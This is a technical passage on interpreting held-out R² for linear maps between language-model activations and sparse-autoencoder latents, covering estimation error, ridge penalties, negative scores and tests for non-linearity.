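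Fold spreads call for caution partly because the folds are not independent. With five folds, any two of the fitted maps share three quarters of their training rows. Bates and colleagues show that standard errors that ignore this dependence are too small. In their example, with 90 rows and 1,000 predictors, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. Their corrected method is also called nested cross-validation, but its inner loop estimates the variance of the error instead of choosing λ.

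Hawinkel and colleagues extend this to R². Write E for the map's mean squared error and T for the constant's. Both are uncertain, and they tend to rise and fall together because they come from the same targets. To a first approximation,

Var(R²) ≈ [Var(E) + (E/T)² Var(T) − 2(E/T) Cov(E, T)] / T².

Hawinkel and colleagues estimate the covariance by resampling the data. When they used 5,000 gene-expression levels to predict traits of 62 rapeseed plants, R² for the number of seeds was 0.42, with a standard error of 0.20 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.82. *Out-of-Sample R² with Standard Error Estimation* (Hawinkel, 2026) provides the method as an R package, which by default repeats ten-fold cross-validation 200 times. To compare two maps onto the same target, Hawinkel and colleagues recommend testing the difference in squared error directly, since the constant's error is the same for both.

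The formula treats rows as independent, so applying it to individual tokens would make the standard errors too small. A simple alternative is to resample whole test documents with replacement and recompute R² each time. This shows how much the score depends on the choice of test documents, but not how much it would change with different training text.

A shuffled-target baseline shows what scores the procedure produces when X has no relation to Y. The researcher permutes the rows of Y, chooses λ again, refits the map, and scores it as before. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of scores to compare with the real one. Hawinkel and colleagues note that this distribution is centred below 0, because a map fitted to noise predicts less accurately than the constant. A real score can therefore be higher than the shuffled scores and still be negative, which would be evidence of some relation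 between X and Y but not of a useful linear map.

Permuting single tokens also destroys the similarity between neighbours, so a score inflated by leakage can easily beat this baseline. Shifting all of Y by a fixed number of rows, wrapping the end round to the beginning, breaks the alignment with X but keeps each text's internal order. The shift has to be longer than a document, or the paired rows will still share a topic. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses circular shifts alongside shuffled blocks and random features with matched autocorrelation, and compares each real score with the highest-scoring available control.

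## What a negative held-out score means

A held-out R² clearly below zero, such as −0.2, means that the fitted map predicts worse than a constant. It is not stronger evidence against a linear relation than a score of 0. If Y is a highly non-linear function of X, or has nothing to do with X, the best linear map still scores zero on data from the same distribution, and no relation between X and Y can make its score negative. The cause must be the fitting, a difference between the training and test data, or the way the researcher computed the score.

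### The floor at zero

For a single target y, the population linear fit is

ρ² = 1 − min E(y − xᵀb − c)² / Var(y),

where x is one row of predictors, E is the average over the distribution that the rows come from, and the minimum runs over all coefficient vectors b and constants c. One candidate is b = 0 with c equal to the mean of y. Its squared error is exactly Var(y). The minimum can't be larger than the error of any candidate, so ρ² can't be negative. The earlier example of temperatures spread evenly between −20 and 20 sits exactly at this floor: the best line for predicting |p| is flat, although p determines |p|.

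This argument holds only if the regression includes the constant c. Suppose the software omits it, the predictors have mean zero, and an unrelated target has mean 10 and variance 1. The best coefficients are then zero, so the map always predicts 0. Its mean squared error is 101, so R² is −100 even with unlimited data.

The same reasoning applies to the training rows, with averages over those rows in place of E, so an exact least-squares fit with a constant never has a negative training R². Stopping gradient descent too early makes the training R² too low, but not negative, if the coefficients start at zero, the constant starts at the training mean, and the steps are small enough that the training error only falls. R² can be negative on new rows because the coefficients minimise the error on the training rows instead.

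### The cost of estimating the coefficients

To see how far below zero a fit can fall, take one target and centre all the data. Write the target as y = xᵀβ + ε, where β holds the coefficients of the best linear map and ε is what that map leaves unexplained. The variance of ε is σ² = (1 − ρ²)Var(y). Substituting this into the least-squares formula gives the estimated coefficients

b = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

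The second term is the estimation error: the regression has fitted part of ε as if it were signal. If ε behaves like independent noise, the expected squared error on a new row is

σ² + σ² · tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹Σ],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the predictors and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If XᵀX were exactly nΣ, the trace would be p/n, so each coefficient would add σ²/n to the error. In a real sample, some directions of X vary less than they do in the population. The inverse is large in those directions, and this makes the trace larger than p/n.

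Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the limit as n and p grow together with p/n fixed below 1. The second term tends to

σ² · (p/n) / (1 − p/n),

a known result from random matrix theory. The total error on a new row is then σ²/(1 − p/n). Dividing by Var(y) and subtracting from 1 gives

held-out R² ≈ (ρ² − p/n) / (1 − p/n).

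The score is negative exactly when ρ² is smaller than p/n. For example, with half as many predictors as training rows, the best linear map must explain half the target's variance for the fitted map to match the constant prediction.

With 500 predictors, a target with ρ² = 0.3 and 1,000 training rows, p/n is 0.5 and the expected score is (0.3 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.40. With 10,000 rows, p/n is 0.05 and the expected score is (0.3 − 0.05)/0.95, or about +0.26. The expected score changes from negative to positive only because there is more training text.

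In this formula, p counts only predictors that are not linear combinations of one another. An unpenalised fit to Kaneko and colleagues' 12,288 SAE pre-activations for GPT-2 Small would therefore have p = 768, and with 100,000 tokens its estimation error would be below 1% of the unexplained variance. The latents after the sparsity step don't have this redundancy, so with all 12,288 as predictors, p/n would be about 0.12.

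### Where the formula is only a guide

The limit assumes that ε is independent of the predictors and has constant variance. It also assumes that the predictors are linear mixtures of p independent components with finite fourth moments, which rules out the most extreme outliers, and that no direction has vanishing variance. Under these assumptions, correlation between predictors does not raise the fit's expected error, because an invertible mixing of the columns leaves the least-squares predictions unchanged. The large condition number of Whipp's data therefore does not raise it either.

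Network data break the theorem's assumptions. Tokens are not independent samples, so the effective number of rows can be well below n. Some latents are also far from the well-behaved predictors the theorem assumes. For example, a latent that is active on only two training tokens gets its coefficient from those two tokens.

In a feed-forward block, ε is the part of the block's function that the best linear map misses, not random noise. It is uncorrelated with the predictors, but its size can depend on them. If ε is largest on tokens with extreme activations, which are the rows that most influence the coefficients, estimating the coefficients will add more held-out error than the formula gives.

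Some of these departures are harmless. Hastie and colleagues also analyse a target that depends partly on features missing from X. If the missing features are independent of the ones in X, their contribution acts as extra noise. The formula already counts this noise as unexplained variance, so it needs no further correction.

### More predictors than rows

When p exceeds n, standard software often returns the perfect fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares, and Hastie and colleagues analyse that choice. For uncorrelated predictors with equal variances, their result translates into

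held-out R² ≈ ρ² · (n/p) − (1 − ρ²) / (p/n − 1).

The first term is the signal that the fit recovers. The n rows span only n of the p possible directions of β, so the fit recovers a fraction n/p of the signal on average. The second term is the error from fitting noise in the training data. It is very large when p is just above n, because the fit then has barely enough freedom to pass through every training point and needs very large coefficients to do so. With more predictors, the fit can spread the same noise over many small coefficients, which adds less error on new rows.

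If ρ² is 0.5 or less, this score is negative for every p above n. If ρ² is larger, the score can become positive again once p is far enough above n. With ρ² = 0.8, for example, this happens when p is more than a third larger than n.

The table applies these results to the example with 500 predictors and ρ² = 0.3. The last column uses ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| Training rows | p/n | Training R² | Held-out R², least squares | Held-out R², best ridge |
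|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| 250 | 2 | 1.00 | −0.55 | 0.04 |
| 600 | 0.83 | 0.88 | −3.20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.40 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Going from 50 rows to 600 makes the least-squares score much worse. This is the peak in the double descent curve, and a researcher who tests only a few small sample sizes could wrongly conclude that more data does not help.

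### What ridge changes

Ridge regression removes most of the problem because a large enough penalty turns any map into the constant. The best penalty therefore can't give an expected score below zero on data from the same distribution. Under the assumptions of the table, and with the columns standardised, the best value in the formula (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY is

λ = p(1 − ρ²)/ρ².

In the example, this penalty is about 1,170, whatever the number of rows. It is strong at 1,000 rows, where it more than halves a typical coefficient, and weak at 10,000. A very small penalty such as 0.01, chosen only to make the matrix invertible, would barely change any of the least-squares scores in the table where n is greater than p.

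The researcher doesn't know ρ² in advance, but can choose λ by cross-validation instead. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for independent rows and equal-variance predictors, choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation does as well in the limit as using the best λ. When the rows are tokens, all tokens from a document should go in the same inner fold, as explained earlier.

The table understates how well regression can do on one kind of data that may be common in networks. Hastie and colleagues also study predictors that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, and a target that depends on the same variables. Extra predictors then help to average out the noise. In their calculations, the error keeps falling as p grows beyond n, and at large p/n the best penalty is close to zero. If several thousand features mostly reflect a few dozen properties of the text, a regression with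 more predictors than rows can work well without any explicit penalty. So p/n above 1 is a reason to suspect estimation error but doesn't prove it.

### The negative medians in TinyLlama

Estimation error may explain much of the result of Whipp's check on TinyLlama-1.1B. TinyLlama's activations have 2,048 entries, compared with 768 in the three models of the main survey. The median per-feature scores given earlier were −0.02 for an early block and −0.21 for a deep one. Whipp calls the result "directional only" but takes it as confirmation that a feed-forward block of this size is very hard to replace with a single layer.

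The expected score depends on the number of training rows. Whipp gives no separate count for TinyLlama, but the row counts used elsewhere in the study would leave roughly 12,000 or 24,000 training rows. Whipp does not calculate the scores for these counts, but they follow directly from the formula. With 12,000 rows, p/n is 0.17, and a target with no linear relation to the input would score about −0.21. With 24,000 rows, p/n is 0.085, and the score would be about −0.09.

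The deep block's median is therefore what one would expect for a typical output with ρ² near zero and 12,000 training rows. If there were 24,000, the formula can't account for −0.21 even with ρ² = 0, so something else must have lowered the score. Possible causes are dependence between tokens, outlier tokens, and the test rows coming from the end of the text and so from different articles.

For the early block, solving the formula for the population fit gives ρ² = 1 − (1 − R²)(1 − p/n). A score of −0.02 corresponds to a population fit of about 0.15 with 12,000 rows or 0.07 with 24,000. So a typical output in this block probably has a weak linear relation to the input, despite its negative score. The same correction raises the slightly positive pooled scores to between 0.12 and 0.23.

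These corrected values are rough, but they still mostly support the conclusion that a single linear map fits these two blocks badly, and the deep one very badly. The negative medians do not support the stronger claim that TinyLlama's blocks are further from linear than any block in the smaller models. GPT-2's block 8 scored 0.22 with 768 predictors, and fitting that many predictors on 12,000 rows lowers the held-out score for an unrelated target by only about 0.07. At TinyLlama's width, the drop with the same number of rows is about three times as large. Keeping it to about 0.01 would take around 100 training rows per predictor, or 205,000 tokens.

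A two-layer network that Whipp trained on the same two TinyLlama blocks did better than the linear map, with pooled scores of 0.09 and 0.25. This suggests some non-linear structure, but the comparison isn't quite fair to the linear map. Hastie and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent early is closely related to a ridge penalty, so limited training may have reduced the network's estimation error, while the exact linear solution had no such protection. A ridge fit with a well-chosen λ would be a better baseline.

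### Test data from a different distribution

A score can also be negative when estimation error is close to zero. The earlier regression on warm-country temperatures learned the formula y = p for a network that computes y = |p|. This map has only one predictor and fits the warm-country data perfectly, but it gives the wrong sign below zero. At −10, for example, the network gives 10 and the map gives −10. On temperatures spread evenly between −20 and 0, the map's mean squared error is 533. Always predicting the training mean of y, which is 20, gives an error of 133, so R² is 1 − 4 = −3.

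More rows from the warm country would not improve this score. The best linear map for any one distribution still scores at least zero on that distribution. This includes the cold country, where the line y = −p fits perfectly. But a map fitted on one distribution can score below zero on another. Here the shift makes the constant's predictions worse too, but by less than the map's.

With text, the shift can be a change of subject, language or format between the training and test documents. It can also be a change in token position, as when the researcher fits on short prompts and scores on long ones. If a target is an exact linear function of X everywhere, a perfectly fitted map stays accurate after any such change, but a map that only approximates the network on the training text may fail badly on other text.

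The size of the negative score depends partly on the baseline used to compute it. The same predictions score −15 instead of −3 when the baseline is the mean of the test targets, which is 10. On small test folds, the choice of baseline can matter even without a shift, as in the earlier football-ticket regression.

### Maps that no one fitted to the pair

The most extreme negative scores come from maps that are not least-squares fits from X to Y. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on several models at once so that each latent stands for the same concept in all of them. Their main experiment uses CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder, and DINO, a model trained only on images. Each of the three has its own linear encoder into 8,192 shared latents and its own linear decoder out of them. To predict DINO's activation for a picture from the picture's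 caption, they run CLIP's text activation through its linear encoder, keep 64 latents, and apply DINO's linear decoder.

With 64 latents selected separately for each model, predicting DINO from CLIP's text encoder scored −4.485, which means the squared error was about five and a half times that of predicting DINO's mean activation. The reverse prediction scored 0.304.

A score of −4.485 does not show that captions hold no linear information about DINO's activations. If they held none, a least-squares map with enough data would score about zero. By default, training penalises errors in these cross-model predictions, but each is only one of nine terms in an objective that also includes every model's reconstruction of itself. The encoders and decoders are trained jointly on all nine terms, and no step solves for the best linear map from one model to another.

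A prediction that correlates well with its target can still have a very negative R² if its scale is wrong. Suppose the two have the same mean and a correlation of 0.8. R² is 0.64 if the prediction's standard deviation is 0.8 times the target's, but 2 × 4 × 0.8 − 4² = −9.6 if it is four times the target's. Regressing the target on the prediction, with one slope and one constant, would bring R² back to 0.64.

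Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report results that fit this reading, though they don't test it. In a comparison of three image models, including Swin, the score for reconstructing Swin's activation from its own latents was −9.542, even though a model's activation holds information about itself. With ten models, the score for predicting Swin from the text encoder of another model, SigLIP, was −222.031.

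Selecting one common set of 64 latents for all models raised the score from CLIP's text encoder to DINO to 0.407. The selection adds up the latents' scores over all the models, including DINO, so the choice of latents given to the decoder depends partly on the target. The score therefore isn't an estimate of what the captions alone can predict.

### Finding the cause

A sequence of checks that take little effort can usually distinguish between these explanations. The order suggested here, which isn't an established protocol, puts the checks that need no new data first, except that a learning curve comes second because it is so informative.

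The first number to look at is the training R². If it is negative, the software has left out the constant, misaligned the rows of X and Y, or failed numerically, and the held-out score means nothing yet. If it is high while the held-out score is negative, the ratio p/n shows whether estimation error is a plausible reason. For unpenalised least squares with p below n, the training R² is about 1 − (1 − ρ²)(1 − p/n), so

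(1 − ρ²)² ≈ (1 − training R²)(1 − held-out R²).

In the example with 1,000 rows, the training score of 0.65 and the held-out score of −0.40 give 0.35 × 1.40 = 0.49. The square root of this is 1 − ρ² = 0.7, so ρ² = 0.3. The population fit can therefore be calculated from the two scores together, although neither is close to it. If p/n is tiny and the two scores still differ widely, as they do between the warm and cold countries, estimation error can't be the reason.

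Next, the researcher refits the map on increasing amounts of training text and scores every version on the same test rows. If estimation error is the cause, the score rises and levels off near ρ². In TinyLlama, a target with no linear relation to the predictors would score about −0.21 at 12,000 rows and −0.02 at 100,000. If the score levels off clearly below zero, the training and test data probably differ. The smallest sample should have well over p rows to avoid the dip at n = p. The added rows should come from new documents, not more tokens from the old ones.

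Ridge regression with penalties λ up to very large values is useful when no more text is available. If the score becomes positive at some intermediate λ, X does predict Y linearly, and noise in the coefficients had hidden this. If the score only rises to zero as λ grows, there is no sign of a usable linear relation at this sample size. If the score is still clearly negative when the coefficients are almost zero, the map is predicting the training mean, and the score is negative because its denominator uses the mean of the test rows.

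Shuffling the targets measures the estimation cost directly, without relying on p/n. The researcher breaks the link between X and Y as described earlier, refits with the same λ, and scores again. For least squares, both the real and the shuffled score contain the same factor 1/(1 − p/n), which cancels:

1 − ρ² ≈ (1 − real R²) / (1 − shuffled R²).

In the 1,000-row example, the shuffled score would be about −1, and 1.40/2 gives 0.7 again. If the real and shuffled scores are both −0.21, the result is consistent with no linear relation, whereas a real score of −0.21 with a shuffled score near zero suggests a shift in the data. The circular shift described earlier is a safer way to shuffle than permuting single tokens, because the similarity between neighbouring rows also increases the estimation error.

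Comparing random folds with blocked folds then shows whether differences between documents cause the negative score. If the score is about equally negative under both, the cause is probably estimation error. If it is positive with random folds and negative with blocked ones, the map relies on something shared by tokens within a document that doesn't carry over to other documents. The positive score may come entirely from leakage, or the relation between X and Y may differ from document to document.

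The last check is to replace Y with a target known to be linear in X. In a feed-forward block, a natural choice is the hidden neurons' values before the nonlinearity. With n above p, exact least squares should predict them with an R² of 1, apart from rounding. A lower score means the code has a fault, such as rows shifted by one token, or the fit hasn't converged. This check can catch problems like the unfinished gradient-descent fit in Whipp's study.

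A second version also tests how much estimating the coefficients lowers the score. The researcher creates an artificial target by summing the columns of X with random weights and adding enough independent noise to make ρ² equal to 0.3. If the regression achieves the score that the formula predicts for this target, but scores much lower on the real target than its p/n can explain, the number of predictors is not the main problem. The likelier causes are errors that are correlated within a document, errors concentrated on outlier tokens, or a relation that changes between the training and test text.

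## Downstream features that are determined but not linearly predictable

If the checks for estimation error, shifted data and faulty code find nothing, a low score means that ρ² itself is low. The target can still be an exact function of X. In GPT-2, the input to a feed-forward block determines its output, yet Whipp's held-out R² for blocks 5 to 9 lies between 0.22 and 0.40. Estimation error explains little of the shortfall, since the correction described earlier raises the lowest score only from 0.22 to about 0.27.

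### AND and XOR

Suppose X consists of two independent bits, a and b, each equal to 1 half the time. The target a AND b is 1 only if both bits are 1. Its best linear approximation is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, which gives −1/4 when both bits are 0, 1/4 when one of them is 1, and 3/4 when both are. The true values are 0, 0 and 1, so the prediction is always off by 1/4. The mean squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the target is 3/16, so ρ² is 2/3.

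The target a XOR b is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. XOR is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so it is uncorrelated with a, and likewise with b. The best linear map is therefore the constant 1/2, and ρ² is 0. Adding the product ab as a third predictor makes both AND and XOR exactly linear in the predictors, since AND is ab and XOR is a + b − 2ab.

These scores depend on how often the bits are 1. If each is 1 with probability p, ρ² is 2p/(1 + p) for AND and (1 − 2p)²/(1 − 2p + 2p²) for XOR. At p = 0.01, AND scores 0.02 and XOR scores 0.98, which reverses the usual ranking. Two rare bits are almost never 1 together, so XOR is nearly the same as their sum, while AND is 1 only in the rare case that a linear function of the bits predicts poorly. Most SAE latents are rarely active. A downstream latent that is active only when two unrelated upstream latents are both active will therefore look almost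 unpredictable, but one that is active when either of them is will look almost linear.

### Thresholds and sparse latents

A target can also have a low ρ² when it depends on a single upstream feature. Suppose the feature z has a standard normal distribution and the target is max(0, z − t), which is zero up to the threshold t. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, find the best linear fit to such functions using Stein's lemma, which implies that for normal inputs the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the function. The target has slope 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so the best line's slope is P(z > t), the share of inputs on which the target is above zero. The line therefore explains a variance of P(z > t)², and dividing this by the target's variance gives ρ².

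| Target | Share of inputs above zero | ρ² | R² if z² is also a predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z + 2) | 97.7% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| max(0, z) | 50% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| max(0, z − 2) | 2.3% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| max(0, z − 3) | 0.13% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All four targets apply the same rectifier to the same feature. For max(0, z − 2), the best line has a slope of 0.023, because a steeper one would make large errors on the 97.7% of inputs where the target is zero. How linear a network is therefore depends on both its activation function, such as ReLU or GELU, and where its neurons' inputs fall relative to the bend.

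An SAE applies such a threshold to every latent. In Kaneko and colleagues' SAE for GPT-2 Small, the average latent is active on 0.26% of tokens. Top-k selection leaves surviving scores unchanged instead of subtracting a threshold from them. If we treat the cut-off as fixed and the scores as normal, a latent with that frequency has a ρ² of about 0.025, even if X contains its exact pre-activation. A researcher who averaged R² over thousands of such latents might conclude that the layer is very non-linear, although the only non-linear step was in the SAE.

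Rerunning the regression with the pre-activation as the target separates the two possibilities. If the pre-activation scores high and the latent scores low, the threshold is responsible. If both score low, the cause lies further upstream or X lacks necessary information. Even when the pre-activation scores high, the linear map may be poor at predicting when the latent is active. Suppose the map predicts a normally distributed pre-activation with an R² of 0.9, and the latent is active above two standard deviations. Applying the same threshold to the predictions finds only about 60% of the tokens on which the latent is active, because many of their pre-activations are only just above the threshold.

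The normal distribution is a pessimistic assumption for a clean latent. If the pre-activation is near 0 on most tokens and near 5 whenever some concept appears, with little in between, the threshold hardly changes it and ρ² stays high. ρ² also stays high if X contains a latent with the same threshold. For example, if the residual stream carries a feature forward unchanged and the SAEs at both layers apply the same threshold to it, the upstream latent predicts the downstream one perfectly.

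### Non-linearity and missing inputs

XOR scores 0 when X contains both bits. It also scores 0 when X contains only a, but then the target is no longer a function of X at all, and no regression of any shape could predict it. To separate these cases, let η² be the share of the target's variance that the best function of X would explain, with no restriction on its shape. The shortfall of the linear map then has two parts:

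1 − ρ² = (η² − ρ²) + (1 − η²).

The term η² − ρ² measures non-linearity, and 1 − η² measures the information missing from X. If X contains both bits, η² is 1, so the whole shortfall comes from non-linearity. If X contains only a, η² is 0, so the whole shortfall comes from missing input. In a regression from a feed-forward block's input to its output, η² is always 1.

Between two layers of the residual stream, attention lowers η² because it brings in content from other positions. The researcher can check for this by adding the attention output at the current position to X. X then determines the stream after that layer, so η² is 1 again. A large rise in the score shows that the regression had lacked content from attention, and any remaining shortfall in ρ² is due to non-linearity. The check does not show that attention itself is linear, because the researcher has supplied its output.

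Using SAE latents as predictors also removes information, because an SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly. The network's next layer takes the whole activation as input, including the part the SAE leaves out, so a regression from the latents can have η² below 1 even across a single feed-forward block.

### More flexible regressors

Since η² is unknown in most experiments, researchers estimate a lower bound on it by fitting a function more flexible than the linear map. They fit both on the same training rows and score both on the same held-out rows. Each needs its own regularization penalty, chosen within the training data, and must converge.

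Quadratic regression, the closest method to the linear fit, adds the square of each predictor and the product of each pair as new columns, then uses least squares as before. It would recover AND and XOR exactly, and the table above shows that it nearly recovers max(0, z). But it misses most of max(0, z − 3), so a feature with a low quadratic score may still be a very simple function of the predictors.

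The number of columns is the main obstacle. An activation with 768 entries has 295,296 squares and products, about 25 times the number of training rows in Whipp's survey. Belrose and Rigg had 307,720 for images of 784 pixels. The covariance matrix was too large for their graphics card's memory, so they computed starting coefficients directly from the network's weights, assuming normally distributed inputs, and then adjusted them by gradient descent.

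Their network had one hidden layer and learned to recognise handwritten digits. On artificial inputs imitating the digits, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance of its outputs, even at the end of training. The linear approximation became much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic one stayed almost constant. This gap between the regressors showed that the network had begun to use relations between pixels that a weighted sum can't express but products of pairs can.

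Kernel ridge regression predicts a new row as a weighted sum of its similarities to all training rows, without needing a list of products. With a suitable measure of similarity, it can approximate any smooth function given enough data. Fitting it requires solving a system with one equation per training row, so 100,000 tokens need a matrix of 10 billion entries unless the researcher uses an approximation. A small neural network often takes less compute. Whipp fitted one with a single hidden layer to four blocks, alongside the exact linear map and a trained map that adds 16 products.

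| Block (numbered from zero) | Exact linear map | Linear map with 16 products | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 |
| llama-160m, block 1 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 |
| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 |

A gap in favour of the flexible regressor is evidence of non-linearity, provided that the linear map is the exact solution or a well-tuned ridge fit. The size of the gap is only a lower bound on the non-linear part. Since η² is 1 for all four blocks in the table, the non-linear part for block 1 of llama-160m is about 0.6 of the variance, of which the network captured 0.08. The network had 768 hidden neurons, compared with 3,072 in the original block, and was trained on tens of thousands of tokens at most.

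If there is no gap, the relation may be linear, X may lack the inputs, or the regressor may be too weak. A researcher who didn't know that these blocks have no other inputs could easily have blamed missing information for most of the shortfall. One way to test the regressor is to give it an artificial target of known shape, such as the product of two columns of X or a thresholded sum of several. If it can't learn this target from the available rows, its failure on the real one is little evidence that the relation is linear or that X lacks the inputs.

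Making the regressor much stronger creates the opposite problem. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a transcoder as a feed-forward network trained to reproduce the input-output mapping of one of the model's blocks, with a wider hidden layer that is mostly inactive on any one input. With enough data and no limit on its hidden layer, such a network could approach an R² of 1 on every block. It would then have relearned the block, and its score would show only that the input determines the output, which we already knew. On a residual stream, a strong regressor might also compute a property that the model itself never computes. Researchers who use flexible probes have developed control tasks to address this problem.

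The useful regressors are therefore those with a known limit, because their advantage over the linear map shows what it lacked. For example, an improvement from adding products of two features suggests conjunctions, and an improvement from thresholding the linear prediction suggests a cut-off. A preliminary method in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, replaces feed-forward blocks with a sparse mixture of linear maps, only a few of which are active on any input. If such a mixture fit a block well, the block would be close to linear on each of many kinds of input, even if no single map fit them all.

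### Whipp's search for products

Whipp tested whether products explain what the linear maps miss. For each of the 36 blocks in the survey, Whipp held the exact linear solution fixed and trained an additional term limited to rank 16, which amounts to 16 products of learned weighted sums of the input. Whipp stopped training when the held-out score was best, so the additional term couldn't lower that score, and its measured gain is, if anything, slightly too high.

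The median gain was below 0.01. The largest was 0.13, in block 2 of Pythia-160m, followed by 0.08 in block 1 of llama-160m. Across the blocks, the gain had almost no correlation (0.004) with how much the linear map had missed. In block 4 of llama-160m, the linear map missed 61% of the variance and the products recovered 0.4%. Such a small gain is surprising at first, because the blocks of llama-160m multiply two projections of their input by design.

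Whipp concludes that the missing part is not a "single low-order multiplicative interaction" and suggests that it is of higher order or spread over many interactions. The experiment supports the conclusion well, but it doesn't show which of the two suggestions is right. A block of llama-160m has 3,072 hidden neurons, each with its own product. If all of them contribute a little, the block could be close to quadratic and 16 products would still capture almost none of it. Whipp accepts that a higher rank might recover more. A fit with several hundred or several thousand products would help settle this, though it would need many more tokens than the survey used.

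### Latents before and after a feed-forward block

Researchers have compared linear and non-linear maps between SAE latents since at least December 2023, when Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman did so for five layers of Pythia-70M in *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*. They hoped to write each latent after a feed-forward block as a weighted sum of a few latents from before the block. To see how much accuracy this would lose, they trained four kinds of map by gradient descent: a linear map, a linear map followed by ReLU, a network with one hidden layer, and the same network with a final ReLU.

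Adding the final ReLU made little difference to either the linear map or the network, but both versions of the network had lower losses than both linear maps. Riggs and colleagues compared the linear map with the plain network separately for each latent. They counted a latent as linear if the network's loss was lower by less than 0.001, after dividing by a measure of the layer's overall activation size. By this standard, 78% of latents were linear in layer 1, 96% in layer 2, 97% in layer 3, 98% in layer 4 and 99.1% in layer 5.

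The exceptions were few but large, which is why the network could be clearly better on average in a layer where the linear map did nearly as well for 99% of the latents. In layer 5, the network's advantage was 1.56 for one latent and 0.012 for the next largest. Many of the worst-fitted latents were outlier features, with very high values on the same kinds of token as the outliers described earlier.

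Some of their examples show why a linear map can work here. One output latent was approximately 0.26 times a latent for "former", plus 0.23 times one for "old" and 0.10 times one for "young". This sum behaves like an OR without double counting, because a token can be only one of these words. Another output latent was a latent for "said" minus one for "said" shortly after a quotation. If the second is active only where the first is, the subtraction gives "said" without a quotation shortly before it, which would otherwise need an AND.

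The percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the threshold of 0.001, which Riggs and colleagues call "sort of arbitrary", does not depend on how much each latent varies. The target max(0, z − 3) in the table above has a variance of 0.0002, so even a constant would predict it with an error below 0.001. It would therefore pass as linear even though its ρ² is only 0.01. Rare latents could pass in the same way. Dividing the difference in loss by each latent's variance would avoid this, because the result is the difference in per-feature R².

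Riggs and colleagues also describe their curves as training losses and report no separate held-out score. If every batch contained new text, training and held-out losses would be nearly the same. If some text was repeated, the network probably overfit more than the linear map because it has more parameters, and the true share of latents for which a linear map is good enough would be higher than reported. The choice of threshold biases that share in the opposite direction.

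Farnik and colleagues later used a different measure to study the same kind of mapping in several Pythia models. They varied one latent before the block, held the others fixed, and recorded how one latent after it responded. Of 10,000 such response curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were zero below a threshold and straight above it, and 2% had some other shape. They trained their SAEs so that each output latent would depend on few input latents, and this training also increased the share of straight lines.

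A linear regression could still explain less than 88% of the variance, because a function can be linear in each input separately but non-linear in all of them together. For example, ab is a straight line in a for any fixed b, and so is a + b − 2ab, which equals XOR when a and b are bits. XOR would therefore pass this test perfectly, although a linear regression on fair bits would explain none of its variance.

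### Predicting what an SAE leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation. The error is the activation minus its reconstruction, so the activation determines it exactly, but many researchers had treated it as noise. They recorded about 247,000 activations from the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitted the map on 150,000 of them and scored it on the rest. The R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE.

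The models' activations have fewer than 5,000 entries, so p/n was below 0.034 and estimation error can't explain the low scores. The split was random over tokens from 300 texts, so related tokens ended up in both the training and test sets, which may have raised the scores a little. Engels and colleagues also considered whether the map was only correcting SAEs' tendency to make reconstructions too small. If so, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would be near 1, but they found about 0.5.

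Engels and colleagues interpret the linear part mainly as features that the SAE has not yet learned. If the dictionary has no entry for a direction, the activation's component along that direction ends up in the error, and a linear map can recover it from the activation. As the SAEs became wider, the non-linear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided that the number of active latents did not change. They infer that larger dictionaries alone may never remove it. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part. This difference is in the expected direction but small.

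*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives some support to this interpretation. It compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of it, as we would expect if these SAEs had learned more of the linear features in their domain.

One proposed explanation for the non-linear part is that a linear map may be unable to recover the features from an activation even when the activation is a sum of feature directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds an SAE that picks one feature, subtracts its contribution, and picks the next from the remainder. Each feature's value is linear in the remainder at that step, but the remainder depends on which features were picked earlier, so no single linear map from the activation gives all the values.

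Theory suggests that such features could be common. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) analyzes how many dimensions an activation needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. With non-linear decoding, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. With linear decoding, the requirement grows almost as fast as k². When m is very large, doubling k roughly doubles the first requirement and nearly quadruples the second. A network could therefore store many more features than a linear regression can recover from its activations.

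## What a high held-out score means

A high score is normal when the regression predicts a later layer of a transformer from an earlier one. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so much of the later activation may be the earlier one, and a linear map can score well by copying it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, compares a transformer to a program in which each layer sets some components of the stream, no component is set twice, and later layers can read them all. In such a network, a regression across one layer would predict every component set before that layer with an R² of 1, whatever the layer computes.

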